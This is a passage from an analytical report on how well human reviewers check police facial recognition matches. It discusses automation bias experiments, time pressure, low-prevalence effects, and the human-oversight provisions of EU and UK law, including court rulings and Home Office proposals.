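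The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces. An investigator with a day to spare can ask for a better picture, but only if they realise they need one.

It is hard to tell how common these failures are, because the inspectorate's "small number" cannot be turned into a rate. British police ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). If officers relied too heavily on the result in one search in 1,000, that would be about 250 cases a year. The inspectorate had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing an investigation. That could help solve crimes, but it also gives investigators more matches to check.

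US police have made the same mistake. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) attributes wrongful arrests in Florida to officers who treated possible matches as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate.

An operator can compare the faces carefully and correctly report that they look alike, and an investigator can still wrongly treat this as an identification. Giving the operator more time would not fix this problem. Similarly, as people passed on the alert at Kenwood High School, they treated it as more certain.

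Pete Fussey, who observed the first London trials, said that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but that some investigators had taken the computer's suggestions at face value. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, stressed that they were committed to using it ethically and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

### Why extra time goes unused

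A reviewer with hours to check a match may have little reason to use them if nobody records the check. New York's rules require a written record of why police requested a search, and a report on any match that a supervisor approves. They do not mention recording what the peer reviewers thought, how long they looked or which candidates they rejected, so the paperwork could be the same for a careful review as for a glance.

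Poor records also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In an earlier review, the inspector general could not audit the search process, partly because of how police altered images before searching (Biometric Update, *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*). The current policy allows only cropping, rotation and brightness correction. The Legal Aid Society (2025) complained that the Special Activities Unit had not properly documented its searches. In Britain, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said police were not logging their use of retrospective searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why.

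Peer review is also weaker when reviewers know a colleague's answer before they look, as in New York, where they receive a candidate the colleague has already picked. In the earlier example of two reviewers who must both accept a match, only 4% of false matches got through, because the reviewers' mistakes were independent. If the second reviewer approved half of the first reviewer's choices without checking them, 12% would get through. Hiding the first reviewer's answer would help keep the judgements independent.

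Under the policy, if reviewers disagree, the supervisor will also tell staff to keep investigating for a possible match. This is much milder than the practice at Romford, where reviewers who disagreed sent officers to intervene. But one reviewer's doubt still does not end the search, and each further attempt is another chance to find a lookalike.

Reviewers of retrospective searches may also get little feedback. After a live alert, an officer can often find out within minutes whether the match was right and tell the reviewer. A mistake in a retrospective search may emerge only when a court case collapses, if at all, and even then the reviewer may not hear about it. Reviewers can't learn from mistakes they never hear about, even if they have plenty of time for each case.

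According to Amnesty International, the New York police stopped tracking the accuracy of facial recognition in 2015 after finding that the error rate was too high. Amnesty, which wants to ban the technology, based this on police documents it obtained with another campaign group. The police department points out in its policy that the US standards agency NIST routinely tests the department's facial recognition software. Those tests are useful, but they don't measure how well the department's staff judge the matches.

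### Is this a fair comparison?

Retrospective searches are harder than live ones in some ways, so their failures don't show that extra time is useless. A live camera films people in a place the police have chosen, while the image used in a retrospective search may come from a badly placed shop camera. The databases are also much larger than a live watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory measured the error rate per comparison for live software in 2022. At that rate, about a quarter of searches against 16.5 million records would produce at least one false match. Retrospective searches use different software and often worse images, so this estimate is only a rough guide to the effect of database size.

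The reviewer also has to judge a list of candidates. If police are looking for one person, at most one person on the list can be right, and sometimes nobody is. Suppose a search returns 20 people, none of whom is the culprit. A reviewer who rejects each wrong candidate 95% of the time would still accept at least one of them in 64% of searches, if the mistakes were independent. The same 95% rate would be excellent in London's live deployments, where false alerts are so rare.

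Wrongful arrests are also much easier to see than the ones reviewers prevent. Legal Aid has seen seven involving facial recognition in five years. If New York police ran 26,000 searches in each of those years, that would be one known wrongful arrest for every 18,600 searches. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because Legal Aid does not represent everyone the police arrest. But reviewers may also have rejected thousands of lookalikes whom nobody has counted. In the Williams case, the first unit found no match, perhaps because its reviewers correctly rejected the lookalikes.

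An accepted false match can also do more harm after a retrospective search, because it is harder for the person to disprove. In a live deployment, the police are looking for a known person, so a passer-by can use a passport to show that they are someone else. In a retrospective search, the police are trying to identify an unknown offender, and a passport would have confirmed only that Williams was the man in the database photograph. To clear himself, he needed evidence of where he had been.

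## What do experiments show about speed and automation bias?

Police records rarely show whether a reviewer was right to reject an alert. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by choosing the photographs themselves, so they know which pairs show the same person. They can also vary the viewing time or the software's answer while keeping everything else the same. But the experiments are less realistic than police work, because a participant's mistake doesn't lead an officer to pursue anyone.

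### Comparing strangers' faces

Most people can easily recognise a friend in a photograph, but they find it hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, put the average error rate on standard tests at 20% to 30%, even under good conditions. People with no time limit usually answer in five or six seconds. By that measure, the nine seconds left for review in the walking example would be enough time to answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

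The comparison is harder when software has picked the faces because they look alike. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built a test from real Australian passport photographs. Software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. Participants had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, was the applicant. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant.

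| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, without finding any matches.

The 18-second limit was probably not the main cause. In a separate experiment without a limit, 36 students spent only about ten seconds on each list and got 45% of the lists right for adults and 39% for children.

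The photographs of adults were almost ten years apart on average, which made the test harder. Reviewing live alerts is easier in one respect, because the reviewer has only two faces to compare. But a false alert shows a lookalike that software picked from a large number of people.

Experience made no measurable difference among the passport staff, who had worked there for between two months and 26 years. Individual scores among the staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%. The examiners did better mainly because they were less likely to pick the wrong person. They overlooked true matches about as often as everyone else. This is encouraging, because a reviewer must be able to tell similar faces apart to catch a false alert. But there were only seven examiners, and they may have been unusually good at the task before any training.

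Natural ability can matter as much as training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional talent for faces, scored 76% on the same passport test. In a different test, participants judged pairs of images showing the face and body. Super-recognisers scored 97%, examiners 90% and students 82%.

People also make face-matching errors when the person is in front of them. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. An officer in the street who relies on a person's face instead of their documents could repeat the reviewer's mistake.

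### When the software has already answered

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Participants with a mostly reliable computer aid missed problems that it did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether something similar happens with faces. Students judged 210 pairs of photographs, 195 of which showed the same person. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was correct for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. The researchers told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels and another 30 to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong.

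A pair of different people labelled "same" is the laboratory equivalent of a false alert, so the results can be written as catch and loss rates. The unresolved pairs show what people did without an answer from the software. The last column gives the sensitivity measure *d*′ introduced earlier, calculated from the group averages.

| Instruction | Label | Catch rate | Loss rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
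| Ignore the labels | Unresolved | 63% | 24% | 1.0 |
| Ignore the labels | Same | 61% | 19% | 1.2 |
| Check carefully | Unresolved | 69% | 26% | 1.1 |
| Check carefully | Same | 48% | 15% | 1.0 |

Among the students who checked carefully, a "same" label reduced the catch rate from 69% to 48%. It also reduced the loss rate, which suggests that the label didn't simply distract them from the faces.

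Signal detection theory explains why both rates fell. In this model, a reviewer scores each pair on how alike the faces look and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. If the reviewer gets worse at telling faces apart, the scores for true and false matches overlap more, and the reviewer can't catch as many false matches without losing more true ones. If the reviewer only becomes readier to say yes, the threshold drops but the scores stay the same. The reviewer then accepts more false matches and more true ones, so both rates fall. That is roughly what happened here, since sensitivity (the ability to tell faces apart) barely changed.

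Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, reached the same conclusion in a larger experiment. They gave 376 volunteers a paper questionnaire with 12 test pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no labels. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that either a computer or another person had made the decision. In each labelled group, half of the volunteers saw a given pair with one label and half with the other, so the labels carried no useful information.

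Volunteers accepted 25% of the false matches when the label read "same" and 17% when it read "different". They also accepted more of the true matches with a "same" label, 72% compared with 66%. Their ability to tell the faces apart did not measurably change. Near the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the label could move someone from undecided to leaning towards a match.

Volunteers had no time limit, and most finished the questionnaire within 15 minutes, so a deadline cannot explain the effect. Blind faith in computers is not a good explanation either, because the label influenced volunteers just as much when they thought it came from a person.

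Trust can make the influence stronger, though. In a third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann gave another 30 students feedback at first and showed them no wrong labels until the last third of the test. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. Each student saw only one such wrongly labelled pair, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But this experiment is the closest to an accurate police system, which gives reviewers a long run of correct alerts before a false one.

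Other details on the screen can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a suspect's face with three candidates. In one task, they randomly gave the candidates different confidence scores, and participants rated the one with a high score as looking most like the suspect. In another, they added random biographical details, and participants most often misidentified the candidate whose details suggested guilt. Reviewers may be biased in the same way if they can see what offence someone on a watchlist is wanted for.

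### Are people and software better together?

In five experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, most people matched faces more accurately with the software's help than without it. But on average they did worse than the software alone, because they missed its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers. This happened even though the researchers had told them exactly how accurate the software was.

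Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later compared these results with statistical models of how two sources of advice can work together, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that the participants performed in line with some of the least efficient models.

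Hua and colleagues recruited 129 people online, who each judged 78 pairs of faces. After each answer, participants saw the software's answer and could change their own. They knew the software was right 92.3% of the time. Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with the software's help, which was still less accurate than the software alone.

Participants corrected 1,513 of their own mistakes after seeing the software's answer, and abandoned a correct answer 138 times. The gap is large mainly because the software had far more chances to help than to mislead. Judging by the published averages, participants switched to the software's answer about half the time when it contradicted a wrong answer, and about 40% of the time when it contradicted a right one. So they were only slightly better than chance at knowing when to defer. They overruled roughly a quarter of the software's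 mistakes and a sixth of its correct answers.

Hua and colleagues point to earlier research in which statistically combining independent human and software judgements gave better results than either alone. The people in these experiments had useful information, but used it badly once they had seen the software's answer.

Accuracy alone cannot determine whether a police force should keep its reviewers, because it gives every mistake equal weight. A force might reasonably accept losing several correct matches to avoid one wrongful stop. But the experiments show that adding a person to accurate software does not necessarily make the combined decision more accurate.

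### Two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues summarise experiments, including earlier work by Bindemann and Fysh, on how much time people need to compare faces. When the faces appeared for a fifth of a second, accuracy was about 60%, compared with nearly 90% when people had two seconds or no limit. In other experiments, though, both trained examiners and novices did worse with two seconds than with 30. People also did worse when they had to answer within two or four seconds instead of ten.

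Hua and colleagues then added software. Each participant saw a third of the pairs for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. The faces then disappeared, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. This table's figures for people alone are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| Viewing time | Correct alone | Correct with software | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
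|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Giving people ten seconds to look instead of two improved their accuracy by about five percentage points when they worked on their own and by about two when they used the software. They were still more than 12 points less accurate than the software alone, so the extra time did not make the average person a reliable check.

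People relied on the software more when they had less time, as the last column shows. This was partly because they made more mistakes when they had only two seconds, so the software disagreed with them more often. They also switched to the software's answer far more often when unsure, on about 30% of pairs when they had only guessed, compared with 7% when they had felt certain. Similarly, in Barragan, Howard and colleagues' *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), software had more influence when face masks made the comparison harder.

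The researchers expected people to accept more of the software's mistakes when time was short, but they did not find a statistically significant effect. When the software was wrong, its answer reduced people's accuracy, relative to their accuracy on their own, by 44% with two seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 31% with ten. This pattern fits the prediction, but the software made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with an easier test produced the same general pattern, also without statistical significance.

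The procedure may also have made people more independent than police reviewers are. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the software's, whereas an officer looks at the faces because the software has already matched them. But an officer can usually look at the photographs again after receiving the alert, which the participants could not do.

### Pathologists with a countdown

Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results on whether people rely more on software when time is short. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rice and colleagues (2008), who found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less. The results may differ partly because some researchers measure reliance by how often people agree with the software and others by how much people check for themselves. In a medical experiment that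 Hua and colleagues describe, people under time pressure who had an automated aid searched X-rays less thoroughly, which suggests more reliance.

Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment is useful because the participants were experts doing a familiar task. They asked 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each specialist judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, the specialists judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown for each.

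| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements given up for a wrong AI answer | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Share of the distance moved towards the AI estimate | 48% | 54% |

The AI improved the estimates overall. The researchers measured automation bias against a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted a case when a specialist had been on the correct side of the cut-off alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), and the countdown did not affect the rate. Goddard and colleagues' (2012) review of medical research found similar rates, between 6% and 11%.

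A rate of 7% sounds low partly because it is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. By the same measure, the rate in Hua and colleagues' experiment was 1.4%, even though participants gave up about 40% of their correct answers when the software contradicted them. A police force that measured automation bias as a share of all alerts would get an even smaller number, because its software is rarely wrong.

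The countdown made the specialists give the AI slightly more weight. On average, a specialist who estimated 20% and saw an AI estimate of 40% would have moved to about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it.

Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made the errors from automation bias more severe, because the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. This evidence is weaker, since each condition had only 19 cases and they varied widely. A rough calculation suggests that a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some specialists may have crossed the cut-off simply because they judged the same image differently two weeks later.

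More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. This helps when the AI is wrong, but it could also lead them to ignore good advice.

### Why less reliance can be worse

If someone under time pressure stops following the software, it may look as though they have escaped automation bias. But whether their decisions improve depends on what they use instead. Suppose that software is right 90% of the time. With no deadline, a reviewer follows it without question in 70% of cases and uses their own judgement in the rest, where they are right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is

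$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 85.5\%$$

Now suppose that a deadline makes the reviewer follow the software in only half of cases, and that their own hurried judgement is right 60% of the time. Accuracy falls to

$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 75\%$$

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people relied on the software more, not less, when they had only two seconds to look. The added reliance made up for over half of the accuracy they lost by having less time.

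A rise in rejected alerts during a busy hour would therefore be poor evidence that reviewers were checking carefully. They might be rejecting correct alerts because they had no time to study the faces.

### When wrong alerts are rare

People tend to miss things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger (2014) in which participants compared pairs of faces. When half of the pairs showed different people, participants missed a quarter of these mismatches. When only one pair in ten was a mismatch, they missed nearly half. Other researchers have found the same effect among professionals.

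When a police system is nearly always right, false alerts are rare, so the low-prevalence effect should make reviewers accept too many alerts. It should make them reject too many when most alerts are wrong. In Baltimore County's schools, fewer than 1% of weapon alerts required a call to the police, so staff may dismiss a real gun. Passport staff who search lists for fraudsters also risk missing a true match, because only about one application in 400 is fraudulent, according to one estimate that White and colleagues cite.

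Accepting alerts more readily can be a sensible response to accurate software. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of false alerts and wrongly rejects 25% of correct ones, which is a sensitivity of about 1.35. The table shows what happens as this reviewer accepts alerts more readily but stays equally good at comparing faces. It assumes 10,000 alerts, 50 of them false, as in London's recent record.

| | Cautious | Readier to accept | Accepts almost everything |
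|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 75% | 50% | 6% |
| Loss rate | 25% | 9% | 0.2% |
| False alerts caught, of 50 | 38 | 25 | 3 |
| Correct alerts rejected, of 9,950 | about 2,490 | about 880 | about 20 |

The reviewer in the middle column has the catch rate that Papesh and Goldinger found when mismatches were rare. That reviewer misses 13 more false alerts than the cautious one but rejects about 1,600 fewer correct ones. They still reject about 35 correct alerts for each false one they catch. The right column shows that a reviewer with this sensitivity would have to miss almost every false alert to reject as few alerts as London's reviewers do, which is at most 0.2%.

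If London's reviewers really caught four of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 while rejecting hardly any correct ones, either they were much better than this imaginary reviewer or some of the false matches were obvious.

Mueller and colleagues tested the effect with real software that made no mistakes on their photographs. Participants judged 160 pairs, only 16 of which showed different people. One group of 54 saw the software's similarity score for each pair, and another group of 56 saw only whether the software classified the pair as a match. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the second group was more inclined to answer "match" and made more errors on pairs showing different people. This shift was already present in the first 40 pairs.

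The scarcity of mismatches probably produced much of this bias, since a further 111 people who had no software were not significantly less inclined to say "match" than those who saw only the verdict. Seeing the scores reduced the bias. The scores also helped people recognise uncertain cases, since people changed their confidence less when a score was close to the threshold. Because the software made no mistakes, the experiment could not show whether scores help people catch them. No participant was right every time, although agreeing with the software throughout would have achieved that.

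Police reviewers see false alerts far less often than participants in any of these experiments saw mismatches. About one alert in 200 is false in London, so a mismatch rate of 10% is about 20 times higher. At London's rate, a participant would have to judge about 2,000 pairs to see ten false matches, which would be hard to fit into an experiment. The laboratory results suggest which way reviewers' behaviour will change, but it would be risky to assume that catch rates measured with one mismatch in ten pairs also apply at one in 200.

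### How far do students resemble officers?

Students and online volunteers are probably a reasonable stand-in for officers without specialist skills, at least for comparing two photographs. The Australian passport staff did no better than students, and their length of service made no difference. However, Mueller and colleagues mention a study in which German passport officers outperformed novices. The longest-serving of those officers did worst, so their advantage may have come from their initial training.

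Students are a poor guide to what specialist examiners can do. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* that the people who did best with software's help tended to be good at matching faces without it. A police force that chose its reviewers for this ability might get better results than the averages suggest. The researchers also found that people trusted the software more after using it, so officers who use it every week could come to trust it more than a volunteer does after half an hour.

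Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tried to make the setting more realistic by copying the search screen that Italian police use. They tested 180 untrained people, arguing that most operators are not experts in matching faces. When the list did not contain the right person, participants made fewer false identifications if they saw several faces together rather than one at a time. But participants had to memorise the suspect's face first, which a police reviewer with both photographs on the screen doesn't have to do.

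The source of time pressure also differs. A countdown for each image resembles the deadline a reviewer faces when a person is walking away from a camera. It is less like the pressure in a hospital, which Rosbach and colleagues say comes from the number of cases waiting. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that a single time limit for a whole batch can do more harm than a limit for each pair, so short experiments with separate countdowns may understate the effect of a long queue.

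Officers also have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment. Mueller and colleagues suggest that border staff might be less inclined than the study's volunteers to accept a match, because they know how serious it is to let someone through on another person's passport. A police reviewer who fears losing a violent suspect can be more inclined to accept one.

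## What does the law ask of the reviewer?

In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, students who knew that some of the software's answers would be wrong still caught fewer false matches when the label read "same". Knowing about automation bias doesn't ensure that people resist it, but European law relies on a similar warning. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of the bias.

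The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, also covers most of the conditions for real oversight described earlier. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, override that output in any situation and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

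Article 14 sets no minimum review time, catch rate or loss rate. It arguably implies some minimum time, because a reviewer cannot interpret an alert and override it if the chance to act passes before they look at it. But a regulator or court would have to decide what that minimum is.

### Two reviewers, unless they are police

The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance, as in live facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule would not cover gunshot or weapon alerts, because they don't identify a person.

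The Act doesn't define "separately". Under Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory introduction, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic logs of the two checks could be enough. A log can show that two people pressed a button, but it may not show whether the second already knew the first one's answer.

EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. A country could therefore let one police officer confirm a match, while a private security firm would still need two people. The exception has a practical justification, since a suspect may walk away during a second check. But the police can detain the person, so a mistake may do more harm. Article 14 requires no other safeguard in place of the second reviewer.

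Police are still subject to a weaker rule in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It limits their use of real-time biometric identification in public places to a few purposes, such as finding kidnap victims or people suspected of serious crimes. They may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect. The word "solely" leaves open how much the officer has to contribute to the decision.

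Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU planned to apply it to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

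Regulators will then have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. A short quiz could show that a reviewer knows what automation bias is, but an examiner would need a test with false matches, like the one suggested earlier for police auditors, to find out whether the reviewer resists it.

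### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

British law addresses human review indirectly, by restricting decisions that no human takes. Under section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018, police could not take a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on someone or otherwise significantly affected them. The section did not define how much a person had to contribute before a decision stopped being solely automated.

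The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced section 49 and added a definition under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It also narrowed the ban on these decisions, as the table shows.

| Basis of the significant decision | Old section 49 | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| A face match | Banned unless the law requires or authorises it | Banned unless the law requires or authorises it, or the person explicitly consents |
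| A number-plate match | Banned unless the law requires or authorises it | Allowed with safeguards |

The difference arises because the law treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive. For other data, the safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or ask for human intervention. The campaign group Statewatch wants the government to reverse the easing of the rules on automated decisions in law enforcement.

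Police can leave out those safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid harming an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The human review then comes after the decision, when it may be too late to prevent a wrongful stop.

It is unclear how often these rules would apply to an alert in the street. An arrest is plainly a significant decision, but a brief conversation may not be. The police can also argue that a human is involved because an officer always carries out the stop, but an officer who approaches someone only because a handset has buzzed has contributed very little to the decision. Whether the rules apply therefore also depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement.

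The 2025 Act gives little guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful. The only factor it requires police to consider is how far profiling (the automated evaluation of things like a person's behaviour or reliability) produced the decision. It doesn't mention the time available or the reviewer's accuracy. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could probably set a measurable standard without another Act.

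The Information Commissioner's Office gives more detailed advice in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, although it wrote this before the 2025 Act and mainly for organisations other than the police. The guidance says reviewers should be active participants, with the authority and competence to go against the system. They should weigh its recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. The guidance sets no minimum time, but an officer who has nine seconds, as in the walking example, would struggle to do all of that.

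The guidance also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The warning is sensible but hard to apply to accurate software. London's reviewers appear to reject very few alerts. They may be accepting nearly all of them without looking, but excellent reviewers would also accept nearly all of them, because nearly all are correct. A regulator could tell the difference by testing the reviewers, but not from how often they agree with the system.

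### What the courts have decided

The first major British case was *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence.

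*AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, explains that the force had also breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The lower court had given weight to an officer's check of every match before anyone acted on it, but the Court of Appeal did not accept this check as a substitute for investigating the software. It noted that people also make mistakes when identifying others, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence.

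A British court has decided that a police force cannot avoid its duty to look for bias in the software by relying on a reviewer whose reliability is uncertain. This is probably the most important British ruling on human review of alerts. However, the court did not require the force to measure how reliable its reviewers were.

Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on someone who was scanned but not stopped to be negligible, and held that the number of people affected did not give it more weight. It mattered to the court that the system deleted unmatched people's data almost instantly, before anyone could look at it. So the law relies on human review to protect the few people whom the system flags, but protects most passers-by by keeping their data from human view.

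Thompson and Carlo brought the second case after Thompson's wrongful stop in 2024. They argued that the Metropolitan Police's new policy still left officers too much discretion. Holgate and Farbey rejected the claim in April 2026. They held that a broad discretion can be lawful as long as its scope does not depend in practice on the will of the people using it. The policy met this test because it limits live facial recognition to three kinds of operation, has rules on watchlists and locations, and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment as proportionate.

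One of the claimants' experts, Martin Utley, had calculated that the rules on crime hotspots could allow cameras in 85% of the force's area, a figure later revised to 62%. The judges found these figures unhelpful. They reasoned that a rule can cover a large area without being arbitrary, and that Utley had left out other restrictions in the policy.

The case was mainly about officers who decide where to put cameras and whom to look for, and much less about those who review alerts. The judges noted that under the policy, reviewers decide whether a match is "viable", and that an alert alone should not normally be grounds for arrest. If a person is uncooperative, an officer who honestly believes it is necessary may still arrest them before making further checks, but must make those checks as soon as reasonably practicable. The judges did not examine how well reviewers do their job. A reviewer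 who accepted every alert would be a poor check on the software, but the policy would be just as clear and foreseeable.

The claimants' narrow case left several questions open. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) confirms that they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They did not rely on the equality duty either, so the ruling in Bridges about human checks still stands. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, adds that the court did not consider whether the force needed to use the technology, or whether the policy would suit permanent cameras like those in Croydon. The judges also declined to decide whether the force had improperly reused watchlists.

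Big Brother Watch announced on the day of the judgment that Thompson was seeking to appeal, and began raising money for an appeal. There appears to have been no ruling on one by early December 2026.

### The Home Office's plan

The law may change before any appeal court rules. When the UK government opened a consultation in December 2025, it described the existing legal basis as a patchwork of common law, data protection law and human rights law. In its official response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises a single statutory framework for police and other public bodies.

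The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the main proposals, which include a new independent watchdog to monitor police forces. The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using facial recognition. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice, and could use the technology only where they believed wanted people might be present. Independent testers would have to check it for bias by age, gender and race.

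The announcement does not propose a minimum review time or a test of the reviewers. It mentions a human decision only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who lists a police officer's final decision among the reasons to trust the technology. The independent tests would therefore cover the software but not necessarily the reviewers, whom the police present as a safeguard against its errors. The government could still correct this in the code of practice.

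William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The phrase seems to refer to oversight of police forces, not of individual alerts. But he has also seen forces work differently at recent deployments, and a watchdog with powers of audit and inspection could find out whether their reviewers do too.

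### Does requiring a human decision help?

Webster had earlier told the Home Office that the new rules must prevent policing from becoming the automatic execution of an algorithm's output, as The Stack reported. This argument for requiring a human decision applies even if software compares faces better than people do, because a match only suggests who someone is. An officer still has to decide whether to approach them, how to do it safely and what legal power to use.

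The requirement also makes someone responsible. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that officers who arrest someone on suspicion must have that suspicion themselves. They can rely on information from others, but an order from a superior is not enough. By the same reasoning, an officer could weigh an alert as information but could not treat it as an instruction. If an alert led automatically to an arrest, nobody would have formed the suspicion that the law requires.

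Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, as experiments on automation bias suggest. Green also argues that requiring a check that does not work gives governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial tools, because the presence of a human makes the tools seem safe.

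Supporters of human review can point to the Champions League deployment in Cardiff. If police had acted on every alert instead of the few that reviewers accepted, they would have tried to stop about 2,550 more people.

But the same case also supports Green's argument. Police would probably not have used such an inaccurate system on the public if they'd had to act on every alert. The reviewers prevented a great many stops, but they may also have made it acceptable to deploy software that was not ready. Which effect matters more depends on whether, without reviewers, the force would have tried to stop everyone the system flagged or kept the software in the laboratory.

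The best reply to Green is that a legal system can require both a human decision and good software. In Bridges, for example, the court refused to let the human check excuse the force from investigating bias. Green's own proposal would also allow human review, but a government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have a chance to examine the case before the agency went ahead. The Metropolitan Police would therefore need to know its reviewers' catch and loss rates before relying on the reviewers as a safeguard.

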